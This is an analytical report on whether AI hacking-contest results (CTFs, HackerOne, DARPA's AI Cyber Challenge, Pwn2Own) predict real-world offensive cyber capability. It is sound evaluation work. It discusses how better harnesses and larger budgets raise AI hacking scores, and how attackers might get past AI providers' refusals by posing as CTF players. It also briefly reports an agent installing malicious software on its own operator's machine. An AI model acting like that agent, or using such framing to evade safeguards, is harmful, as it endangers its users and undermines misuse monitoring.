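One of the two was a reverse engineering challenge, a graphical program that revealed the flag if the user typed the right password. The program wouldn't start because the agent's machine had no display, and the agent had spent its whole budget trying to fix that. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the program's code instead of running it. The person also supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. The agent then worked out that it had to reproduce thousands of random numbers, and recovered the flag.

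The developers knew which challenges to return to, and the agent got another attempt at each, so the 5,700 points are not quite a contest score. The agent might have solved one of them on a fourth attempt without help. In the password case, though, the hints dealt with exactly what had stopped the agent, so they are probably why it succeeded. Autonomous scores may therefore be a poor guide to what a skilled person could do with the same agent.

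### Early scores that proved far too low

Getting a model's best performance on a task is called elicitation, and evaluators have sometimes done it badly. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. In its tests of memory errors, a model had to read a program and give an input that would exploit or crash it, without first writing out any reasoning or trying the input.

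Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave models room to reason, a debugger and a way to run Python code. On the simpler tests, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. With this setup, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts.

On the harder tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. But some of these tests had an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed it. On the corrected tests, the model scored 0.26 with the original prompt and one attempt. Giving it either 20 attempts or the new harness raised this to 0.32, and giving it both raised it to 0.55, so repeated attempts helped much more when the model also had good tools.

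A second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 school-level challenges from picoCTF. Google DeepMind had reported a score of 29% for one of its models, and a later team reached 72% with a specialised harness. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues then reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) with simple prompts, standard tools and five attempts, after excluding 15 challenges they considered unsolvable in their set-up.

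These percentages come from different models, so they exaggerate the effect of elicitation. The fairest comparison uses GPT-4o throughout. That model solved 26 of the 85 remaining challenges with the original harness and one attempt, 43 with ten attempts, and 79 with the new harness and five attempts. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that the training data included part of the set, because an agent sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other challenges. But memorization can't easily explain the rise from 43 to 79, since the model was the same.

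More engineering doesn't always help. *STRIATUM-CTF* compared a version of its agent with 55 lines of instructions to one with 4,147 lines of advice and templates. The short version succeeded in 78% of runs and the long one in 87%, a difference that could easily be chance with 45 runs each. The operators noticed that the agent sometimes forgot or ignored its instructions when they were longest.

### The case for crowdsourcing

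Petrov and Volkov use the CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF results to argue for crowdsourced elicitation, in which many teams compete for a prize to get the best score from a model. A single evaluator may overlook a simple change that would greatly improve the score. If many teams try, one of them may find it, and the best entry should be closer to the model's real limit. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes and got results well above what it expected.

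AI vs. Humans supports this argument less than it appears to, because one of Palisade's own agents, the off-the-shelf Claude Code, solved as many challenges as any outside team. The outside teams did beat Palisade's other agent, React&Plan, which Palisade had used to set the difficulty. Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence because CAI solved 20 challenges there, while Palisade's best agent solved only five. An evaluator relying on Palisade's agents alone would have badly underestimated what AI could do in that contest.

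Petrov and Volkov also collected figures on how much work went into the agents. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, while an individual who entered as "imperturbable" spent 17. Both agents solved 19 of 20 challenges. The 17 hours went mainly into prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools that were easier for it to use.

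The other 483 hours were not necessarily wasted. CAI finished 13 places higher, and the contest had little room to reward a better agent except through speed. The individual also started from Claude Code and EnIGMA, the specialised harness that had scored 72% on InterCode-CTF, so the 17 hours exclude the work other people had put into those tools. The 17-hour figure still matters more for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker can start from the same tools.

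The low price of crowdsourcing depends on similar subsidies. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI won $750, or $1.50 for each hour of development, but its makers were building a product anyway. A prize of that size probably wouldn't pay for a good harness in a field where companies had no other reason to build one.

### More attempts and larger budgets

Even with a fixed model and harness, spending more can raise a score. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A longer attempt can also succeed where several short ones would fail, because the agent has time to notice and correct its mistakes.

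AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports tests run with the security company Irregular, in which models could use up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so further gains became steadily more expensive. The runs were still cheap, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

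AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses this in time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of solving tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rose to about 14 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a low fixed token budget can understate both current ability and the rate of progress.

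Contest entrants have budgets too. Tang and colleagues capped their first attempt with Sonnet 4.5 at $3 and even their third at $10, about the average cost of one of AISI's runs. The models and prices differ, but higher caps might well have produced more solves.

Spending more can't fix every failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly across its tasks. On a set of defensive tasks, the agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had already missed the important clue. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best defensive score at a lower cost than some of the models it beat.

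Cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular, may be the more useful figure for an attacker. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An agent that succeeds on one in five $10 runs has a cost per success of $50. That agent might well miss the flag in a contest and score nothing, but $50 would be cheap for an attacker who can keep trying and expects to gain thousands of dollars.

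### Who enters, and what they publish

The evidence so far suggests that placements understate capability. But developers choose which contests to enter and which results to announce, which biases the published placements upward. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing in the top 5% of any given contest has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten contests. Luck can matter even in a single contest. *STRIATUM-CTF* found that its agent got different results under identical conditions on five of 15 challenges, and the system had won its only live contest by ten points.

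A report that gives only the best AI entry doesn't show how an agent picked at random would perform. In AI vs. Humans, the best of seven agents came 20th, while the median agent came 33rd, in the top 21% of active teams. Comparing the best agent with all the human teams shows what AI can do when used well, which is what Petrov and Volkov wanted to know.

The seven agents were also a self-selected group. None of the nine start-ups that Palisade invited accepted, and only one of the three invited research groups and one of the two leading AI companies took part. CAI's developer and the individual entrants entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups declined because they had private customers to satisfy or could already point to their rankings in bug bounty programmes. Some may also have feared a bad public result. The refusals therefore don't show whether the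 missing agents were better or worse than those that entered.

Many developers who publish their placements, including Tenzai and Alias Robotics, are selling the systems that earned them. This gives them a reason to describe a system's costs and autonomy favourably, though it doesn't make their scores false, since the organisers keep the scoreboard. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reasonably complain that AI companies leave out costs when they publish security results, and that Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts at some challenges. In the same paper, they advertise a 98% saving from using Alias Robotics' own model for most of the work, with occasional help from Claude Opus 4.5. They count the company's model as almost free because customers pay for it by subscription.

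### What an attacker would have

An attacker can get much of what these entrants used. Claude Code is an ordinary commercial product, CAI's framework is open source, and $96 is affordable. Expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study at the research organisation RAND in which AI tools did not improve people's performance on hacking tasks by a statistically significant amount. Participants with the tools almost never solved the harder challenges. When the researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

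AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results on simulated networks by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to do it. But someone still has to choose what the agent should attack, and contest organisers do this for every entrant. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, found that agents were highly proficient at directed tasks but less so in a more realistic set-up with less direction.

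The clearest advantage that contest entrants may have over real attackers is that they rarely run into safeguards. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and can close the accounts of people who misuse them. In Tang and colleagues' logs, the assistant refused on safety grounds only 19 times in 2,299 messages, and 91% of the refusals were to people with little experience of AI. One of them had asked for a target's social security number. The autonomous agents didn't have this problem.

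But all of the researchers' Claude Code prompts began by telling the model that it was a CTF player, which was essentially true. An attacker would have to lie convincingly, perhaps for weeks, to a company that might be watching for misuse. Low refusal rates in contests therefore don't show that safeguards would fail against real attacks. Neither do tests run with safeguards disabled, although those are a better guide to what someone with a stolen or unrestricted model could do. An attacker can also download a publicly released model, and then no company can cut off access, but that model may be weaker than the one on the scoreboard.

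Different attackers would therefore have different systems. For a novice with an ordinary account, the closest match in the campus contest is Claude Code, which tied for third place without human help, though safeguards might block some of the novice's requests. An experienced criminal group could add people who notice when an agent is stuck, so the 5,700-point result is a better guide to what it could do. A state agency could have more money, more experts and possibly better models than any team that has entered a contest.

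## Contests to find flaws in real software

Some contests replace the puzzles of a CTF with software that people rely on, such as company websites, databases, phones and browsers. Doing well in one of these looks much more like carrying out an attack, so they provide better evidence for the last premise, that skill shown in a contest carries over to operations. How much better the evidence is depends on what the organisers count as a success.

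Finding a flaw, exploiting it and using it in an attack are different achievements. Finding a flaw means identifying a mistake in a program that could affect its security. Exploiting it means using the mistake to do something the program should prevent, such as running one's own commands on the machine. An attack does this to a particular organisation, whose systems have their own settings and defenders. Many flaws crash a program without giving an attacker control over it, and an exploit that works on a standard installation may fail on the target's systems.

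AI agents used to be much worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In BountyBench, a 2025 test that Stanford researchers built from 40 real bug bounties, the best agent at finding flaws succeeded on 12.5% of them. When the researchers described the flaw to the agents, the best one exploited 67.5%. These figures are now out of date. In the October 2026 study of publicly disclosed memory flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 96%. The tasks were different, so the rise from 67.5% to 96% doesn't measure the rate of progress, but the best models no longer have much trouble exploiting a known flaw in a test environment. The contests in this section mostly provide evidence about finding new flaws.

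### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

HackerOne ranks the people who report flaws through its bug bounty programmes. In 2025, XBOW, a start-up whose AI tests websites for security flaws, reached the top of the US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes this as a first for an autonomous system. In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced that XBOW had also ranked first globally for the second quarter, and concluded that an AI can "perform at the highest level of security research".

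The leaderboard ranks researchers by points, which HackerOne's *Reputation* explains. A researcher gets seven points for a report the company accepts and up to two for a flaw someone else had already reported. A report the company considers merely informative earns no points, one that doesn't apply loses the researcher five, and spam loses ten. If the company pays a bounty, the researcher gets another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that company's average.

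Under these rules, many moderate findings can earn more points than one exceptional finding. A flaw that earns an unusually large bounty is worth 57 points, while four flaws with small bounties are worth 68 in total and nine accepted reports with no bounty are worth 63. Because the bonus depends on each company's average, a $500 bounty from a company that usually pays $200 can earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays $8,000.

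XBOW was well placed to collect points this way. It says HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets and that its system can scan thousands of web applications at once. The company focused on certain kinds of flaw and built software to pick the targets likely to give the best return. A person working alone can't test nearly as many targets, so XBOW could outrank people who would have found more flaws than it did on any single target.

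XBOW deserves credit for publishing what happened to its reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

These add up to 1,044 of the "nearly 1,060" reports XBOW says it submitted. Companies had reached a decision on 886 and accepted 433, or about half. Most duplicates were presumably real flaws someone else had reported first, and counting all of them as correct would raise the share to 72%. Some of the reports marked informative were also correct, but the programme's policy excluded the flaws they described. XBOW's statement in the same article that programme owners confirmed "every submission" is inconsistent with its own figures.

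The 303 unresolved reports came mostly from disclosure programmes, which typically pay no bounty. XBOW says these programmes acknowledged the problems but didn't fix them. If today's rules applied in 2025, those reports supplied about 2,100 of the roughly 3,000 points XBOW got for accepted reports, before any bounty bonuses. HackerOne takes such points back if the company closes the report without resolving it.

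Over 90 days, companies rated 54 of XBOW's reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so two-thirds were medium or low. These ratings cover 885 reports, but companies had accepted or were still deciding on only 591, so more than 250 must have been duplicates or rejected. The number of accepted critical flaws could therefore be well below 54. Even half that number would be a serious result, because XBOW found these flaws in live systems without access to the source code.

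HackerOne drew a more modest conclusion than XBOW did. *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, a review of AI entrants by HackerOne co-founder Prins, says they were getting better at finding low- and medium-severity flaws. According to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, they did best on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual researchers still found most of the flaws that mattered most to businesses. The company gives no counts to support this, and its business depends on those researchers. Its list of flaws that suit AI also includes remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on another person's machine and is among the most serious kinds of flaw.

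People helped establish which targets each programme allowed, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW had also built automatic checks to confirm its findings. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, argues for checks that don't rely on language models, because the models can't reliably judge whether a flaw is real. XBOW doesn't say how many findings its staff discarded, so the acceptance rate measures the agent, the checks and the staff together. An attacker could manage with less checking, because a bug hunter who reports a false alarm loses points and annoys the company, while an attacker loses only the time it takes to try the exploit.

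HackerOne has separated individuals from "AI-powered collectives" on its leaderboard since 5 August 2025. It also publishes rankings that give less weight to volume. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists one that counts only high and critical flaws, and its *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies a researcher's points by their percentiles for accuracy and severity. XBOW did not report its position in any of these rankings. It reported its position in the US ranking, which includes only people who chose to list their country.

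Ranking by money would change the order again. GitHub (2026) restructured its bounty programme in July and set payments for its most trusted researchers at $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for a medium one and at least $30,000 for a critical one. A critical flaw therefore pays at least 30 times as much as a low one, whereas under HackerOne's system one bounty can earn at most about three and a half times as many points as another. Microsoft switched from points to total bounties for ranking its researchers in July 2026. An AI with hundreds of moderate findings could come first in one ranking and much lower in another.

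XBOW stopped pursuing the leaderboard after August 2025. According to a HackerOne press release, autonomous agents submitted more than 560 valid reports that year, and XBOW's 433 accepted reports probably make up most of them. The 2025 ranking therefore largely reflects one company's work over a few months, using models that are now more than a year old.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the all-machine final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, and its later correction to 63 raised the share found from the widely repeated 77% to 86%.

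Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that no single system found all 54, and that even the winner failed on every challenge from one of the Java projects. Their analysis uses the organisers' records and all seven systems' code. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team, but they worked with the organisers and gave every finalist a draft to check.

DARPA wanted systems that would save software maintainers time, and it designed the scoring accordingly. A proof that a flaw existed was worth at most two points and a patch at most six. A system could earn up to seven more for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a related warning, or lose up to seven for linking them wrongly. The resulting ranking is a poor guide to offensive ability:

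| Team, in order of finish | Total score | Points for proofs | Points for patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Team Atlanta got only a fifth of its points from proofs, the part of the contest closest to attacking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth overall but had the second-highest score for proofs. It says it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its answers.

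The rules also affected how the teams built their systems. The only penalty for a duplicate proof was the points lost for being late, so every system submitted proofs as soon as it had them. Duplicate patches lowered a system's accuracy score, so four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all the flaws they knew about. Three systems also submitted patches for suspected flaws they couldn't prove, but only after waiting, in one case until 30 minutes before the deadline. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a preview by one of the finalists, lists willingness to take risks with submissions as one of the main differences between teams. An attacker has no reason to care about inaccurate patches, but the penalty for inaccurate submissions kept Theori, the most aggressive team, from finishing second.

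Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to systems that broke down. One challenge, based on the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on its main machine and never recovered. The contest required the systems to run without human help, but an attacker would have restarted them, so the lower scores probably understate what those systems could do with human supervision.

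The planted flaws were easier to find than the 86% might suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested them with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it misbehave. Fuzzing without any language model found 34 of the 63, including three-quarters of those in programs written in C. The organisers had deliberately made many of these easy to find because they were meant to test patching. The AI systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which is better evidence of what the language models added, but 15 of the 22 were in challenges that specified which recent code change to examine.

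The advertised cost of about $152 a task is an average across all successful tasks, including correct judgements on whether a warning was genuine. DARPA's comparison with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, therefore needs some care. DARPA's slides put the total spent on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. That is far more than $152 but still cheap compared with many bounties, and it is too high as an estimate for one system, since seven systems were duplicating each other's work.

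In this contest, a proof was an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally. The systems didn't have to show that an attacker could take control of anything. Evidence of that has to come from contests that require a working exploit.

### Pwn2Own and zeroday.cloud

At Pwn2Own, entrants bring exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in products such as phones and browsers, and have a limited time to make them work in front of the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative. The Zero Day Initiative's (2026) results from the first day in Berlin in May 2026 show how difficult this can be. Orange Tsai of the security company DEVCORE combined four flaws to escape from a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain a program that an attacker has taken over. Another entrant had an exploit for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but couldn't get it to work in time.

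*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that DEVCORE won the contest with 50.5 points, about twice as many as the runner-up. Luck is unlikely to explain a win by that margin, but it can easily affect the other places. The organisers draw lots for the order of attempts, and a team that uses a flaw another team has already shown gets a "collision". Trend Micro, the Zero Day Initiative's parent company, reports two collisions among the four teams that attacked Anthropic's Claude Code and attributes them to luck.

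AI seems to have affected who could enter. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), an article on a small security blog, reports that submissions rose 450% before the Berlin event and attributes the increase to AI. It also says that the organisers turned away people with working exploits for the first time in 19 years. Trend Micro (2026) confirms that the contest was full for the first time and closed submissions early. The final ranking therefore leaves out an unknown number of people who might have done well, and readers can't tell from a team's points how much of its work AI did.

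The next event, in Ireland in October, produced 98 zero-days, compared with 47 in Berlin. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) lists phones, printers and smart home devices among the targets. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) counts more than 60 entries, with a record number for phones. Exploits for Google's Pixel 10 earned $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The increase in zero-days may not reflect AI's effect, because printers may well be easier to break into than the products in Berlin.

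The clearest AI result comes from zeroday.cloud, a two-day contest that the security company Wiz held in London in December 2025. The targets were open-source programs that cloud services depend on. Theori, which had come third in DARPA's final that August, entered a new tool called Xint Code and won. Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) says the tool found critical flaws in the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB, "beating out every human team".

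Xint Code won, but four other entrants also broke into Redis and two others broke into PostgreSQL, according to the list of attempts in Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI*. Nobody else attempted MariaDB. Daniel Firer, who is listed as an individual, broke into both Redis and PostgreSQL, so the AI beat the next best entrant by one database. The Build, a database blog, reports that Team Bugz Bunnies ran AI-assisted tools against PostgreSQL, so at least one of the teams Xint Code beat was probably using AI too.

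It is also unclear how much of the exploitation Xint Code did. Theori says nobody intervened while the tool analysed the code, and that the exploits shown in London used the top result from each of the tool's reports. Theori doesn't say whether the tool or a person wrote those exploits. The contest is therefore strong evidence that an AI could find serious new flaws in heavily studied software in late 2025, but weaker evidence that it could turn them into working exploits by itself.

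### From a new flaw to an attack

Real targets are most useful as evidence that the AI solved the problem instead of recalling the answer, since an unreported flaw has no published solution. DARPA's planted flaws are weaker evidence of this, because the organisers modelled most of them on old flaws that the language models might have read about. But the planted flaws were new in their details, and *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, says that the systems had no general internet access during the contest, so they couldn't look up answers.

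The targets are also more representative than puzzles, since nobody designed the programs to be interesting to hack. However, entrants often choose which targets to attack. XBOW looked for promising websites, and Theori's three databases were a small part of what zeroday.cloud offered. According to SecurityWeek's *$320,000 Paid Out at Zeroday.Cloud for Open Source Software Exploits*, entrants won $320,000 of the $4.5 million offered across six categories, or about 7%. The results are therefore less informative about an attacker who has to get into one particular organisation.

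Rankings are no easier to interpret when the contest uses real software. HackerOne's points favour volume, DARPA's favoured patches, and a Pwn2Own score can depend on the draw. A HackerOne rank doesn't show how many hours the other researchers worked or whether they used AI, and DARPA's final had no human field. All seven of DARPA's finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so an attacker who can get them running would largely have access to the same systems.

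The flaws that the systems found and nobody had planted are the best evidence of whether contest performance transfers outside the contest. DARPA initially announced 18 such flaws in its final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. In *Hack to the Future*, an account by one of the organisations that handled the disclosures, Woeste says that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates they received. Not all of them were security problems. Developers had already fixed some, and others involved behaviour that the project considered acceptable, such as stopping with an error when given a damaged document.

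The teams then used their systems outside the contest. By Woeste's count, Fuzzing Brain's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and developers have confirmed 43 of them. Team Atlanta's has found 25 in 16 projects. The systems can clearly find flaws in real software outside the contest, but the teams' ranking doesn't match the number of flaws found. Fuzzing Brain had less than half of Team Atlanta's score in the final and has since reported more than twice as many flaws. The teams may have put in very different amounts of work and computing time since then, so this doesn't show that Fuzzing Brain's system is better.

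None of these contests had defenders who were trying to stop the entrant. Some of XBOW's targets had protective software, but their owners had invited people to test them. A bug hunter's job also ends with the report, when an attacker can still have most of the work to do. One of Xint Code's discoveries in London is an example. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-2005* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and confirms that it lets an attacker run commands on the database's machine. But according to The Build, the attacker must already be able to use the database and one of its optional encryption features. An attacker would first have to get that access, perhaps with a stolen password, and since 12 February 2026 would also have to find an organisation that hadn't installed the fix.

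## Ecological validity: how far a contest resembles an attack

Even a contest on real software leaves out much of what an attacker has to do. Critics often say that contests lack ecological validity, roughly meaning that they are too unlike real attacks. The sixth premise, that skill shown in a contest carries over to operations, seems to depend on this resemblance, but a test can predict how well someone will do a task without resembling it. Psychologists have used "ecological validity" for both resemblance and prediction.

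### Two ideas from Brunswik

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a perceptual cue and what it indicates. People judge distance, for example, from cues such as how high up an object appears in a scene, and each cue is reliable only some of the time. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, gives preliminary figures for magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture had a correlation of about 0.6 with its real distance, and its brightness about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect guide and 0 no guide. These correlations are the cues' ecological validities, and they don't measure how lifelike the photographs are.

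A contest placement is a cue in this sense. The ecological validity of placements would be their correlation, across many AI systems, with performance in real attacks, which is what a forecaster wants to predict. Brunswik also distinguished a cue's validity from how much people rely on it, and thought that people probably rely on many social stereotypes more than their validity justifies. People could easily rely too much on placements as well. Petrov and Volkov wanted a result that policymakers would find easy to interpret, but that ease may itself lead people to trust it.

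Brunswik's other idea, representative design, was that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. He complained that psychologists rarely did. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, 274 judges looked at only 12 faces. Another psychologist cited a newspaper report about a crowd that couldn't tell a railroad president from a criminal, and took this as proof that such judgements are futile in general, although the crowd, whatever its size, had judged only two people. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) states the resulting rule that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled.

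Hacking contests have the same imbalance. AI vs. Humans had 403 registered teams but only 20 challenges, and picoCTF had 10,460 teams and 41 challenges. More teams make a placement a more precise comparison on those particular challenges, but they add no information about performance on other challenges or in attacks. Contest challenges are not a random sample of the problems attackers face. Even if they were, an agent that solved 10 of 20 could plausibly have a success rate anywhere from about 28% to 72% across all those problems.

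### How the term came to mean realism

Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean something closer to realism. Hammond dates the change to the early 1970s and calls the new meaning a corruption because it confuses the validity of a cue with representative design. In *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, Kihlstrom (2021) attributes the newer meaning to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both meanings, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment.

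The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research context "is indicative of, or can be generalized to, real-world environments". This covers two properties, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis, writing about memory research, call representativeness and generalizability. Psychologists who test patients make a similar distinction. According to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, they use "verisimilitude" for how closely a test's mental demands resemble those of everyday life. Verisimilitude is a matter of judgement, but finding out whether the test predicts a patient's everyday behaviour requires data.

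The term is easy to misuse because it is loosely defined. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found researchers applying it to stimuli, tasks, settings, data and even theories, usually without explaining how they judged it. They quote Mark Schmuckler's 2001 complaint that people can raise concerns about ecological validity in "most experimental situations". The encyclopedia entry describes researchers using the term as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's. A similar problem arises with AI placements when a developer calls a contest realistic, or a sceptic dismisses it as a game, without naming the feature that matters.

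Schmuckler proposed judging the materials, the task and the setting separately. Pwn2Own, for example, has real materials, since entrants attack products that people use, but an artificial setting, with a time limit and an organiser watching. Holleman and colleagues think researchers should also specify the context they want to learn about. This is good advice for hacking contests because attacks differ so much. A criminal group looking for any company with an unpatched server has a very different job from a state agency trying to get into one ministry without being noticed.

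### Resemblance and prediction

Resemblance is also easy to confuse with three other properties of a test. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the skill it is supposed to measure, so copying flags from a website threatens it. External validity is how well a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. The drop in CAI's success rate at Cyber Apocalypse is a weak reason to doubt the external validity of its score in AI vs. Humans. Predictive validity is how closely scores correlate with a later outcome, such as success in real attacks. The sixth premise depends on predictive validity, and resemblance matters only as a reason to expect it.

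During the Second World War, military recruits took a depth perception test in which they lined up rods at the same distance. Depth perception matters for landing an aeroplane, but Brunswik reported that the scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers landed. His explanation was that the test removed nearly every cue to distance except the difference between the two eyes' views, and that pilots use quite different cues when landing. He added that a "seemingly unrelated test" may be the better predictor.

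Suppose the agents that solve the most cryptography puzzles also break into the most real networks, because both require persistence and careful reading of unfamiliar code. The puzzles would then predict success in real attacks despite looking nothing like them. A realistic contest could also fail to predict success. Suppose a company builds a faithful copy of a bank's network, with invented employees and years of email, but leaves the same default password on every machine. Every agent gets in, so the results can't show which of them would get into a real bank.

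### Six differences between a contest and an attack

Contestants know that every challenge contains a flaw. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt". An attacker may not know how a network is laid out, which machines are vulnerable, or how many flaws they have. Contests are therefore easier, largely because contestants spend less time searching. Suppose one of a company's 50 machines is vulnerable and an agent takes an hour to rule out each of the others. On average, the agent will spend about 25 hours on the wrong machines, while a contestant starts on the right one. An attacker could avoid this delay by running 50 copies of the agent at once, but they would be easier to notice.

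Liu and colleagues built a test that adds some of this uncertainty. They mixed vulnerable machines with fully patched ones, made some machines reachable only through others, and put firewalls in front of some of the websites. The models did worse with several machines than with one, and none got past a firewall. The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. The design is still useful because it varies the number of machines and the defences separately.

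Contest organisers also choose the target and usually reveal what kind of problem it is, which helps agents that are bad at deciding what to do next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* lists decision-making as the weakest stage for the models tested in *PentestEval* in 2025. But contestants can't swap a hard challenge for an easier one, as an attacker often can. A real network may have easier openings than an expert puzzle, such as an unpatched server or a password that an employee has reused. The fixed target therefore makes a contest easier than an attack on one well-run organisation, but possibly harder than an attack on whichever organisation is easiest to enter.

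A contestant who submits a flag learns immediately whether it is correct. This makes the contest easier, especially for language models, which tend to treat a plausible explanation as a working solution. Intruders also get clear feedback on some steps, since a command either runs or fails, but other steps are ambiguous. A machine that was easy to enter might be a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract intruders. Someone who has copied 10,000 documents may not know whether the valuable one is among them.

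In most Jeopardy-style contests, nobody is trying to catch the players, so they don't need stealth. Stealth is probably the most important thing that contests leave out when compared with an attack on a closely monitored network. It matters much less in an attack on a small business where nobody reads the alerts.

Failure has few consequences in a contest. Organisers may limit guesses, but they also restart servers that players crash. An attacker who crashes a real server may lose access and alert its owner. An agent can also harm its own user. The Star's article on the collegiate defence contest describes an agent run by Dan Borges, one of the professional attackers, which began installing malicious software on Borges's own computer to find out what it did. Borges laughed, but a criminal might have lost the machine or left evidence on it. Still, a criminal with many possible victims loses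 little by failing against any one of them.

The time limit is the clearest way contests are harder than attacks. Most contests last one to three days, while an intruder can wait months for somebody to make a mistake. But a short contest can also improve an AI's rank, because agents work quickly and human teams have less time to catch up. Claude would have finished fourth in Airbnb's contest if it had ended after an hour. Longer operations are also difficult for an agent because it has to remain coherent for weeks.

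The survey of penetration testing concludes that contest-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability. That is probably right for attacks on well-defended organisations, where an intruder has to search for a flaw, avoid detection and get things right the first time. It is less convincing for neglected systems, which can be easier to break into than expert puzzles are to solve.

### Adding an opponent

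Some contests include elements of a real attack that Jeopardy-style contests leave out. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 attack-defence matches between AI agents on Hack The Box. Each side had one agent to attack and one to defend, all using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The two sides defended identical vulnerable machines for 15 minutes. Each could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

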